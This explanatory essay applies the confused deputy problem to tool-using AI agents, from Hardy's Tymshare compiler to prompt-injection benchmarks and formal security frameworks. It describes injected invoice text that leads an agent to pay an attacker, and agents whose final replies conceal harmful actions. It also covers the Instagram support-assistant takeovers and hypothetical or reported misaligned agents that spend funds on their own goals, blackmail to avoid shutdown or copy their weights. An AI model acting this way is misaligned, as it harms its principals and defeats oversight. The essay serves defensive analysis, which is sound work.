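# The confused deputy problem and AI agents that act against their principals

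## Background: a compiler, a hijacked agent and a misaligned agent

In computer security, a deputy is a program that has its own authority and acts on requests from others. A confused deputy is one that unintentionally uses its authority for a party who lacks it. Suppose a print server can read every file on an office network, and an employee who is not allowed to open the payroll file asks the server to print it. If the server does so, it is a confused deputy.

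The idea comes from the operating systems of the 1970s. Security researchers and some government agencies, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre among them, now use it to explain how a stranger's email can take over an AI agent, meaning a system in which a language model operates software tools to do a job for someone. That someone, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent is supposed to act, is the agent's principal. (Older security writing uses the word more loosely. For Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a principal is whatever entity in a computer system receives authorisations, so even an account that several people share can be one.)

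An agent can also act against its principal without outside interference. People disagree about whether the confused deputy problem covers that case, and the original compiler story makes their disagreement much easier to follow.

### The compiler at Tymshare

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a three-page paper in *Operating Systems Review*. Hardy calls it "a nearly true story", with some inessential details changed. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

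One of the programs on offer was a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into something the machine can run. It sat in a system directory called SYSX. A customer running it could name a file, and the compiler would write optional debugging output there. Tymshare's staff had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To let it write to STAT, they gave it a permission called a "home files license", which let a program write to the files in its own home directory.

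Tymshare also kept its billing information in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the file's name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open the file for writing, and the operating system did so because the compiler had its licence for SYSX. The compiler then wrote debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them. Hardy doesn't say what the customer intended.

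He then considers the obvious repairs and finds that none works. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output into SYSX, but no directory of that name existed when the programmers wrote the code, and a person with proper access to SYSX might well want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one was added. The code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the staff gave the compiler its licence, and to notice this they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler writes a file.

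Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The customer who ran it lent it his own permissions, and Tymshare gave it the licence. "The compiler serves two masters", Hardy writes, and it had no way to keep their authority apart. It should have used the licence to write the statistics and the customer's permissions to write the debugging output. But when the compiler asked to open a file for writing, it could give only the file's name, not whose permission it was using. If it could have specified the customer's permissions, its request to open BILL for the debugging output would have failed, because the customer had no right to write to BILL.

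Tymshare's engineers at first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use for a request. Hardy describes the compiler as asking for the file "by the authority vested in me by my invoker". This solved the problem with BILL, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had permissions for things other than files. The changes spread through the system. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for when a program may open a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

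### Ambient authority and capabilities

Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), use the term "ambient authority" for the kind of permission that caused the compiler's error. Such authority applies to whatever a program does, without the program stating which permission it is using. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone with a right to enter. A visitor never chooses which of his rights to use, and may not know which one opened the door. Unix file permissions work this way, since a program asks for a file by name without choosing which credentials to present.

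Hardy's preferred remedy replaces this arrangement with capabilities. In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. (The term does not refer here to what an AI model can do.) Saltzer and Schroeder describe it as a ticket, and presenting the ticket proves a right to the object it names. A program cannot guess a capability and has to receive it from somebody who already holds it.

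In a version of the Tymshare system that uses capabilities, the staff give the compiler a capability to STAT and to nothing else in SYSX. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability to the output file instead of typing its name, and he can only give capabilities he holds. The compiler writes its statistics through Tymshare's capability and its debugging output through the customer's. The customer holds no capability to BILL or STAT, so he cannot direct debugging output to either file, even if he knows its name. The compiler needs no list of forbidden files and no code for checking permissions.

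Ordinary computers can do something close to this today. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe a small launcher program that opens the debugging file and then passes the compiler a file descriptor, a handle to that one open file, instead of a file name.

A capability combines the name of a thing with permission to use it, so nobody can supply one without the other. In the original system, the customer supplied the name, the permission came from Tymshare's licence, and the operating system put the two together. Miller and colleagues caution that removing ambient authority does not guarantee a sound deputy. A program that holds several capabilities and tries each until one works can still use the wrong party's capability, so it has to keep track of what each one is for.

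A related rule, least privilege, is that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Tymshare broke this rule by opening a whole directory to a program that needed a single file there. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it doesn't remove the confusion. A narrower licence would have saved BILL, but a customer could still have typed STAT as his output file and ruined the statistics. Hardy warns readers who look for other solutions that STAT needs protection too. The problem is even clearer in the simplified version that Miller and colleagues tell, where the compiler itself keeps the bills, so it needs write access to BILL and still overwrites the file.

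Hardy had a stake in capabilities because he was senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system, KeyKOS, was based on them. He gives no measurements to support his statement that capability systems were usually smaller than their rivals and performed excellently, but the reasoning about BILL and STAT does not depend on it.

### How a tool-using agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. It "cannot act", as Weber (2026) writes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*. To turn a model into an agent, a developer surrounds it with ordinary software and gives it written descriptions of tools, such as one that reads a mailbox and one that sends a payment. When the model's output contains a call to one of these tools, with details such as a recipient and an amount filled in, the software carries out the call. It then adds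 the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next output. In the design described in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026), this loop runs until the agent meets its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

The surrounding software holds the passwords and keys. They are often stored in a file on the user's own device, commonly a configuration file named .env, according to *MalTool* (2026), a paper on malicious tools. The model does not need to see them, because the software attaches them to any well-formed call the model produces. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that when the credential is a fixed key, possession of the key is enough, and the service receiving the call cannot distinguish one that the user's task required from one that an attacker's text caused.

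The text that the model reads is the other half of the problem. The developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have fetched all go into what the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls "a unified input". Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) traces the weakness of current agents to this lack of separation between trusted instructions and outside data. Developers train models to give some instructions priority over others, and Surapani and colleagues accept that this makes unauthorised actions rarer. But the training produces only a tendency, and nobody can verify that it will hold against every text an attacker might write. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data, likewise found no reliable separation between a user's request to fetch a web page and instructions inside the page.

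The agent is more vulnerable than the compiler in this respect. At Tymshare, the customer's text went into an input meant for a file name, so he could use it only to name a file. An agent receives everything through one input, so a stranger can use text to request any action that the tools allow.

### Two invoice agents

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that summarises invoices. In a simplified version of their example, a firm, the principal, has an agent with two tools. One reads the inbox where suppliers send their invoices, and the other makes payments from the firm's bank account. The agent has the payment tool because staff sometimes use the agent to pay bills they have approved. Today they ask it only for a summary of the new invoices.

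Now suppose that one of the invoices comes from an attacker. Below the list of goods is a paragraph addressed to any AI system that reads it, with an order to settle the bill at once and the number of an account. The software fetches the email and adds its text to the model's input, alongside the firm's request for a summary. The model's next output is a call to the payment tool with the attacker's account number in it. The software executes the call with the firm's credentials, the bank finds the credentials valid, and the money is gone. (In the longer version by Surapani and colleagues, the agent passes the payment to a second agent that handles finance, and the fact that the user had asked only for a summary gets lost between them.)

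The attacker here uses indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them. The result is agent hijacking, in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. CAISI sometimes treats the two terms as synonyms, but it helps to distinguish the method from its result.

Hijacking of this kind is easy to produce in tests. For its 2025 study, CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces (one of them a bank) in which an agent has a legitimate task and comes across data containing an attack. The agents ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI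 Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The contestants succeeded far more often against some models than others, but they succeeded at least once against every model.

In the misaligned case, the firm is the same, but every invoice is genuine and nothing in the inbox contains an instruction to the agent. The agent writes its summary, but it also calls the payment tool and sends some of the firm's money to a company that rents out computing time. No one told the agent to do this, and the firm would have refused if the agent had asked. The payment serves an objective of the agent's own, such as securing computing power for itself.

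This agent is misaligned, meaning that it pursues objectives that its principal did not set and would not accept, with no other party directing it at the time. The last condition separates it from the hijacked agent. The common definition is wider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes misaligned systems as those that "have goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly", as quoted in a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Neither definition includes plain mistakes. An agent that misreads a decimal point and pays a supplier ten times too much is still trying to do the firm's work.

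The misaligned invoice agent is invented, but published tests include similar cases. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe leading models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents. They had earlier reported models blackmailing a user to avoid a shutdown. Such results call for some care in interpretation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that many of the most worrying examples come from experiments in which researchers deliberately set up a conflict, for instance by threatening the model with shutdown, to see what it would do.

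The two payments look alike to the bank. Each comes from the firm's own software with valid credentials and spends the firm's money on something the firm did not want. But only the hijacked agent's case fully matches the Tymshare story. The attacker corresponds to the customer, the text in the invoice to the typed file name, and the payment credentials to the compiler's licence. The misaligned agent's case also includes the licence and the damage, but no one in it corresponds to the customer.

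The early papers do not settle whether the misaligned agent is also a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues define a confused deputy as one that somebody has "manipulated into wielding its authority inappropriately", and nobody manipulated the misaligned agent. But a few lines later they say the compiler's fault was using a legitimate authority "for the wrong purpose", which fairly describes what the misaligned agent did with the firm's bank account.

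## The view that a hijacked agent is a confused deputy

People who call a hijacked agent a confused deputy usually mean that if strangers can confuse the agent, its owner should limit what a successful trick can do instead of hoping the agent will see through every one. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made this argument for the agency in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025.

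### Why a language model is "inherently confusable"

The title refers to an attack on websites. Programs give commands to databases in a language called SQL. A poorly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into these commands, so a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and get the database to run it. Attackers have done this for nearly thirty years, sometimes copying or altering a site's entire database.

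In both prompt injection and SQL injection, someone supplies data and the system treats it as an instruction. David C imagines a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. But David C thinks the comparison is dangerous, because engineers who know about SQL injection also know that it has a cure. With a parameterised query, the website keeps the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database can never interpret that text as an instruction.

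The cure works because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model uses all its input in the same way, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and that process gives engineers no place to separate commands from data. Developers can train a model to favour some instructions, mark outside text as data or scan for attacks. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one, and he concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure.

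David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In his definition, an attacker exploits a confused deputy by coercing a system into doing something that benefits the attacker, typically by getting a privileged component to make a request on behalf of someone with fewer privileges. He links the term "confused deputy" to CWE-441, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he argues that they can't repair a language model in the same way, so they have to manage the risk.

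He therefore advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call. The firm with the invoice agent, for example, should ask what a hostile supplier would do with the payment tool. The main protections should be ordinary software that restricts the system's actions regardless of what the model outputs. He likes the simple rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

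David C also sees some value in weaker measures. Marking outside text as data makes attacks harder, and logs of failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining his text. But he warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns against any product whose seller claims it stops prompt injection. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the job may not suit a language model.

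The lack of a boundary may not mean that there is no cure. A clerk reads his manager's orders and his suppliers' letters with the same eyes, yet most clerks don't pay a bill merely because a supplier asks them to. People have to measure how often a model falls for an injection. But even a low failure rate doesn't give the guarantee that a boundary would, because an attacker can keep rewriting his text until something works. That is enough to support David C's advice, even for someone who expects models to improve a great deal.

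### A definition with two clauses

David C's definition is informal and easy to stretch to almost any attack. Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave a much stricter one in their 2016 paper, *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They believed it was the first formal definition of a program that is free from confused deputy attacks.

They work with a very small programming language. A program consists of stretches of code that run one after another, each with some party's authority. Each item in memory has an owner, and code can write to an item only if the party whose authority it uses ranks at least as high as the owner. The adversary can fill one blank stretch of the program with any code he likes, which runs with his own low authority. He wants to overwrite a certain set of items, called the protected items here.

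In simplified notation, let F(a, r) be the value in item r after the whole program has run with the adversary's code a in the blank. Let D(b, r) be the value in r after the adversary's code b has run alone, with no deputy to help it. Both runs start from the same state. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every a and every protected item r, at least one of these conditions holds:

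1. **No adversary control:** F(a, r) = F(a′, r) for any other code a′ that the adversary might have supplied.
2. **Direct adversary write:** there is some code b for which D(b, r) = F(a, r).

An attack requires both clauses to fail for the same item, meaning that the adversary can influence the item's contents but can't set them directly. If the first clause holds, nothing he does affects the item. If the second holds, he could have produced the same result himself, so he didn't need a deputy.

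Rajani and colleagues first apply this to a compiler like Hardy's. The adversary runs first, storing some source code and a reference to the place where he wants the output. The compiler then runs with the highest authority, compiles the source code and writes the result to that place. Suppose he chooses the billing file. The first clause fails because he can change what ends up in the file by changing the source code. The second clause also fails, because he has no right to write to the billing file, so this is a confused deputy attack.

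Capabilities prevent it for the same reason they would have protected BILL. In the capability version of the language, the system checks every value a piece of code computes and withholds any write permission the code isn't entitled to use. The adversary can still give the compiler permissions that he legitimately holds, but he could have written to those items himself, so the second clause is satisfied.

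### The value attack

Rajani and colleagues show that capabilities don't prevent all confused deputy attacks, as many people had claimed they do. Their example is a deputy even simpler than the compiler. It reads an item that the adversary can write to and copies the contents into a protected item that he can't. The destination is fixed in the deputy's own code, so the adversary can't choose it.

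The protected item ends up containing 42 if the attacker puts 42 in the first item, and 41 if he puts 41 there, so he controls the value and the first clause fails. The second clause also fails, because no code running with his authority alone could write to the protected item. Rajani and colleagues call this a value attack.

A capability system doesn't stop this attack, because the adversary never holds, produces or passes on a permission for the protected item. The deputy already has that permission and is entitled to use it, so every check succeeds. Capabilities control who can direct a deputy to an item, but not what the deputy writes to an item it can already access.

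In a variation, the deputy writes either 41 or 42 to the protected item, depending on a yes-or-no value that the adversary sets. The adversary only chooses which number the deputy writes and doesn't supply the number himself, but this is also an attack under the definition, and capabilities don't stop it either.

Rajani and colleagues wrote before there were tool-using language models, and they compare the value attack to SQL injection, but the attack on the invoice agent has the same structure as the value attack. Anyone can write to the firm's inbox, just as the adversary can write to the first item. Only the firm can make payments from its bank account, and the agent already has the payment tool. If the attacker puts a different account number in his invoice, the money goes to a different account, so the first clause fails. He can't order a payment from the firm's bank himself, so the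 second fails too. He also influences whether the agent makes a payment at all, which resembles the variation with 41 and 42.

Giving the agent a capability in place of a password would not help. The agent would still need to hold the capability, because staff use the agent to pay real bills, and the attacker's text would still affect how the agent used it. Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack only under severe restrictions. Roughly, privileged code must never contain or come across a permission for anything that the adversary wants to overwrite. They say these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be having no payment tool while it reads the inbox, which is very close to what David C recommends.

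(Their own alternative is provenance tracking, which labels each piece of data with the parties who influenced it and checks the labels before an action.)

Rajani and colleagues model SQL injection as a value attack, which is compatible with David C's insistence that prompt injection is not SQL injection. The definition of a value attack concerns the form of the attack, and in both kinds of injection an outsider's data influences a privileged action. David C is concerned with the remedy, because a language model has no equivalent of the place where a database can separate the outsider's data from the command.

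The definition needs some adjustment to fit a language model exactly. The programs that Rajani and colleagues analyse always give the same result from the same starting point. A language model may give different results, so two runs could end differently even if the attacker had no influence. A natural repair is to say that the attacker has control if changing his text changes the probability of a payment to his account. With that adjustment, the case for calling the hijacked invoice agent a confused deputy is strong, and it doesn't depend on what the agent believed or meant to do.

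### The Instagram takeovers

Many accounts of the confused deputy describe a narrower case, in which someone asks a deputy for something the requester isn't allowed to have. A series of Instagram takeovers that came to light in June 2026 is a clear example.

Meta, which owns Instagram, had an AI support assistant that could help people locked out of their accounts. Attackers used a VPN to appear to be near an account's real owner, then asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account. In one recording, the attacker typed little more than "Just link my new email address", according to IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'*. The assistant sent a code to the attacker's address and offered a button to reset the password. The hijacked accounts included the dormant Obama White House account and that of the cosmetics retailer Sephora.

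Meta confirmed the breach in a filing with the attorney general of Maine. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Because of a bug in a separate piece of code, the system did not check whether the requester's email address was the one on file for the account. The attacks began around 17 April, and Meta discovered the problem on 31 May. The filing puts the number of accounts at 20,225. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta considers this an upper bound because some of the requests may have come from the real owners.

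This is very close to what happened at Tymshare. The attacker supplied the name of an account, as the customer had supplied the name of a file. Meta's system then used its own power to change the account, without checking that the person asking had a right to the change. It should have checked through the email address on file, because an owner who has lost his password can still show that he controls the mailbox, and a stranger can't.

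Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026), an opinion piece by a maker of tools for controlling agents, uses the case to argue that chat messages, unlike ordinary calls between programs, don't carry the requester's identity. Unless the software adds that identity back before acting, the agent acts on its own authority, whatever the requester's permissions. The piece includes a fix of a few lines of code, in which the function that changes the recovery address also receives the logged-in user's identity and runs only if that user owns the account. Because the identity comes from the login, nothing said in the chat can change it.

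(The repair is a little too simple for account recovery, since a user who is locked out can't log in. Meta's planned fix was to check the email address.)

The takeovers are better evidence about confused deputies than about language models. Attackers could have taken the same accounts through an ordinary web form if Meta had left out the same check. Stack Overflow replies that a human support worker would have sensed something wrong and refused, and that the rest of the system had come to depend on that kind of judgement. This seems right as a warning to companies that replace staff with agents, although swindlers deceive human support workers too. But the attackers took over these accounts just by asking, without having to disguise data as instructions.

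### Whether injected text counts

Stack Overflow's identity check would not protect the firm with the invoice agent. The logged-in user is an employee who is authorized to make payments from the firm's bank account, so the check would succeed and the money would still go to the attacker.

This issue underlies a dispute over what the term covers. On the narrow reading, a confused deputy serves a requester who lacks permission. Surapani and colleagues introduce the problem this way, as an intermediary using authority that "the original requester may not legitimately possess" for a particular operation. In the invoice attack, the original requester is the employee, who does have permission. The attacker wrote a document, which the firm's own software delivered, and never asked the agent for anything the way the Instagram attackers asked Meta's assistant.

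The broad reading includes him anyway. *Silent Egress* describes agents that leak data as confused deputies, but notes that the traditional problem involves doubt about which principal the deputy serves, while injected text creates doubt about "what the principal intended". The agent in that study has a single user, who has asked it to summarise a web page, and it has to work out whether the user also wanted it to send data to some address.

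Surapani and colleagues also take this side, though they call prompt injection "a confused-deputy variant". They arrange the parties in layers, with the human user at the top as the source of authority and the tools at the bottom. In an injection, the agent treats text from the bottom layer as if it had the authority of the top one. An inbox is awkward because the agent needs permission to read it, and strangers can leave instructions in it. An authorisation system therefore has to check both whether the user delegated enough authority for an action and whether the text that prompted the action should have been allowed to do so.

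Hardly anyone argues for the narrow reading against the broad one, and the disagreement mostly shows up in how people word their definitions. The two-clause definition supports the broad reading because it covers anyone who influenced the result and could not have produced it alone, whether or not they made the request. Someone who writes a malicious invoice meets both conditions. But the narrow reading preserves a useful distinction between cases that need different fixes. An engineer who hears "confused deputy" and responds by checking the requester's permissions would have saved thousands of Instagram accounts but would not have helped the firm.

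Supporters of the broad reading also accept that it has a limit. *Silent Egress* attributes the leaks to assumptions about trust that developers build into agents, and explicitly not to misalignment in the model. The principal's intent is in doubt because an outsider has planted text that obscures it.

### How often hijacking succeeds

If language models are inherently confusable, attacks should keep working as the models improve. The evidence mostly supports this, but the success rate depends heavily on the attack.

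CAISI's January 2025 test is now mainly of historical interest. CAISI wrote new attacks and also tested whether repeating an attack made it more likely to succeed. For each of five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, it tried the attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over repeated attempts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the large public contest that CAISI later reported on. Each scenario placed the agent partway through an ordinary job, such as sorting email or reviewing code, and gave the contestant one place to insert text. The contestant could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which harmful action he had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if one automatic check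 found that the agent had carried out the action and another found that its final reply gave no sign of it.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the models date from 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues consider the rates an upper bound because real attackers rarely know so much about the conversation they are attacking. But the rates understate how often agents took the harmful action, because they exclude many attempts in which the agent's reply revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its success rate.

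Even with a success rate of half a percent, contestants who made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 found at least one successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. When Dziemian and colleagues tried a collection of those attacks on the other models, 44% to 81% of them worked, depending on the model. One family of attacks, built on the claim that the agent was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios with only small changes.

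In the newest study, *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They suspected that existing tests were too easy because the injected instructions had little to do with the user's request. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks for a recurring payment to a certain account, for the amount he usually pays for Spotify. The attacker's text is in the subject line of an earlier transfer. In a conventional attack, that text is an instruction to change the user's password. In the paper's "near-target" attacks, it is an instruction to schedule the payment for 2 April instead of 1 April, or to pay 51 instead of 50.

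On AgentDojo, a single conventional attack succeeded between 0% and 2.2% of the time, depending on the model. Near-target attacks that aimed to introduce an error succeeded between 3.4% and 16.4% of the time. The gap was larger for Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained specifically to resist prompt injection. On tasks such as answering questions about a document, with three attempts allowed, conventional attacks succeeded against it on 3.2% of tasks and near-target errors on 36.7%.

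The altered payment is almost a pure value attack. The user wants a payment, the agent has permission to make one, and the attacker changes a single value. The attack is also hard to catch by checking whether the agent is doing its assigned task, because the agent is still doing that task.

The results for the conventional attacks suggest real progress since CAISI measured 11% with AgentDojo's strongest existing attack, but the models, attacks and selection of tasks were different. Gong and colleagues used plain instructions that they didn't adapt to each model, so a determined attacker would probably do better. But the language model that wrote the attacks had seen a correct answer to each task, which a real attacker may not know, and some of the errors are minor, such as a payment that goes out a day late.

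Even when an agent resists hijacking, an attack can often keep it from working properly for its principal. *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, covers 19 models, some of them old or small. On average, the attacks compromised 19.6% of runs as judged by a language model, or 15.4% by a simpler automatic check. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the harder models to hijack, with 8.4% of runs compromised, but its score on the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when an attack was present.

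### How a language model differs from a compiler

At Tymshare, engineers could trace the damage to a request for a particular file. They could change how the compiler made such requests, and the same trick would fail every time. Developers who discover a successful injection have no comparable line of code to correct. They can train the model on that attack, but an attack that fails once may later succeed with the same wording. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks didn't always work again on the same model, which makes a hijacking harder to reproduce and to rule out.

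A language model also reports on its own work, and a hijacked agent's report may hide the attack. Tymshare's compiler destroyed the billing file, but it produced no message saying the bills were fine. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's action in the contest, its final reply also met the criteria for concealment about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. In *Silent Egress*, a small model leaked data in roughly 89% of 480 runs, and checks on its final reply missed 95% of the successful attacks. Recordings of the agent's network traffic revealed the leaks.

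## The case for extending the concept to misaligned agents

The misaligned invoice agent sends the firm's money to a computing company, although nobody has tricked it. Anyone who calls it a confused deputy has to say whom it serves. One answer is that it serves itself. On this argument, an agent can produce an instruction without having any right to give one. Another answer compares the misaligned agent to the customer at Tymshare instead of the deputy. Where several agents work together, it can get a second agent to misuse that agent's own authority.

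### Judging an action by its context

Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that an agent's action can be judged only in context. An order to delete a file, for example, is routine if it comes from the file's owner but an attack if it comes from a stranger's document. They count several things as context, including the user's request, the agent's steps so far, its memory, the parties who have logged in and each party's permissions.

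In their definition, an action is secure only if it has all four of these properties:

- Task alignment: the agent's steps so far fit the objective the user gave it, and that objective is one the agent may pursue at all.
- Action alignment: the action itself serves that objective.
- Source authorisation: the instructions behind the action came from an authenticated source, such as a logged-in user.
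- Data isolation: the information in the action goes only to places where its source has permission to send it.

The running example is a cooking assistant. If a user asks for a recipe and the ingredients, and the assistant starts adding a new skillet to the cart, it has lost task alignment. If it suggests recipes as asked but also switches on the microphone to listen for food preferences, only action alignment fails.

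Checking these properties would require several functions, which Siu and colleagues call oracles. In simplified notation, let o be the user's objective and a the agent's action. I(a) returns the inputs that acted as instructions for a, which can include the user's request, a web page, a stored memory or text the agent wrote earlier. L(x) returns the sources of an input x. T(o) is 1 if the agent's steps fit the objective, and A(a, o) is 1 if the action serves the objective. Otherwise, each is 0. R is a list of permissions written as pairs, so (user, calendar) is in R if the user may use the calendar.

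With these they define four violations that matter here.

A confused deputy arises when a user lacks permission to access a resource, but an agent has that permission and uses it to do what the user asks. For example, a logged-in employee asks for everyone's salary and gets the list because the agent can read the personnel database. This is the narrow reading of the term because it requires that the requester lack permission.

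An agent's action counts as indirect prompt injection only if at least one of the instructions behind it can be traced to an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's request. A recipe website is an unauthenticated source, but following its instruction to bake at 350°F serves the user's request, so there is no violation.

Task drift occurs when T(o) = 0 and no authenticated party approved the change. Siu and colleagues imagine a research agent that is supposed to analyse papers on AI safety but starts recruiting researchers, although no outside party told it to.

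Agentic misalignment occurs when I(a) leads to an objective that the agent generated itself, so that L identifies the agent as the source. In the paper's example, a cooking agent copies its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to another server so that nobody can shut it down. According to the paper, this violates both task alignment and source authorisation because an agent has no authority to set its own objectives.

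### The framework applied to the invoice agent

The firm's agent can commit all four violations with the two tools it has.

| Violation | What happens at the firm | Task alignment | Action alignment | Source authorisation | Data isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | A trainee with no right to make payments asks the agent to pay a supplier, and it does | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
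| Indirect prompt injection | Text in an attacker's invoice leads the agent to pay him | Fails | Fails | Fails | Depends on the firm's rules |
| Task drift | After summarising the new invoices, the agent searches years of old ones for overcharging | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Agentic misalignment | The agent buys computing time for itself | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |

Some of these entries need explaining. Siu and colleagues place the confused deputy under source authorisation, but their formula for that property checks only whether the source has logged in, and the trainee has. Taken literally, their rules catch him through data isolation, because his payment details reach a bank account that he has no permission to use. In the injection case, the attacker's account number travels from an invoice to the bank. The firm has to allow some transfers of that kind or the agent could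 never pay a real bill, so the result depends on how finely the firm writes its rules. The entries for task alignment count the whole run, including the wrong action. (The original formula looks only at the steps before the action, so it would register the change one step late.)

The rows for injection and misalignment are nearly the same. In both, the payment falls outside the task and originates from a source with no right to order it. L returns the attacker's email for injection and the agent itself for misalignment. This similarity is the framework's best support for treating misalignment as a relative of the confused deputy.

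But Siu and colleagues don't take that step. They list confused deputies and agentic misalignment side by side, as distinct violations with separate conditions. They later moved towards the broad reading of the term. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, a position paper from July, call indirect prompt injection the confused deputy problem "in agent form". They still classify misalignment separately, as a kind of task drift in which the agent generated the new objective. (The July paper also measures action alignment against whatever objective the agent is currently pursuing. On that version, buying computing time passes the test of action alignment, because it serves the agent's new objective, and the failure lies in the objective.)

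### The agent as an unauthorised source

The argument for going further than Siu and colleagues is that an agent can be a confused deputy even when the request it fulfils is its own. The firm gave its agent a payment tool to pay bills that staff had approved. An instruction to buy computing time would have to come from someone entitled to decide how the firm spends its money, and the agent isn't. So when it generates that instruction and carries it out, it uses the firm's authority for a party with no right to it. The compiler at Tymshare also had a legitimate licence, but used it to fulfil someone else's request.

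The July paper states the key premise that no entity in the system can give an agent the authority to set its own goals. This seems too strong as a general rule. A firm could tell an agent to look for savings and act on whatever it finds, which would let the agent choose some objectives within limits. But the argument needs only the claim that this firm gave this agent no such authority, which the example stipulates.

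If the agent is an unauthorised source, its ordinary planning would seem to be a violation too. On any job, an agent gives itself instructions that nobody else gave it, such as looking up a supplier's full name before putting it in the summary. The March paper's formula makes an exception for actions that serve the user's objective, even if an unauthenticated source prompted them. Siu and colleagues wrote the exception for things like recipes, but it also covers the agent's own plans, as long as the agent is choosing how to pursue the user's objective and not changing the objective itself.

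The exception means that the check on sources never changes the verdict. The formula separately requires every action to serve the user's objective, and any action that does so also qualifies for the exception. An action that fails the check on sources has therefore already failed the check on action alignment. Siu and colleagues, however, say that each property is necessary. They describe a recipe page that tells the cooking assistant which payment card to use. They call this a violation of source authorisation even though the purchase serves the user's objective, but their formula would allow it. The formula might also allow the altered payments that Gong and colleagues tested, if whoever judged the action thought that paying 51 instead of 50 still served the user's request.

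The misaligned invoice agent's payment is already a violation because it has nothing to do with summarising invoices, so naming the agent as the source only helps explain why the violation happened. Supporters of the extension can accept this because they want to explain the failure, and a firm that knows where a bad instruction came from has a better idea of what to repair.

But the diagnosis depends on I and L, and nobody can yet compute either reliably. Siu and colleagues present them as ideals, describing what a perfect check would need to know. They say that identifying which inputs caused an output is an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and that existing techniques are coarse. Developers can ask a model which instructions it followed, but the model may make up a plausible story afterward.

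Even the definition of an instruction is difficult to apply. Siu and colleagues count an input as an instruction if it caused the action, and they concede that influence comes in degrees. Suppose the invoice agent is asked only for a summary but also pays a genuine bill, which includes the usual words "payment due within 30 days". If those words caused the payment, then under the framework an honest supplier has carried out a prompt injection. If they only informed a step that the agent took on its own initiative, the agent has drifted. No available test can settle which of these happened.

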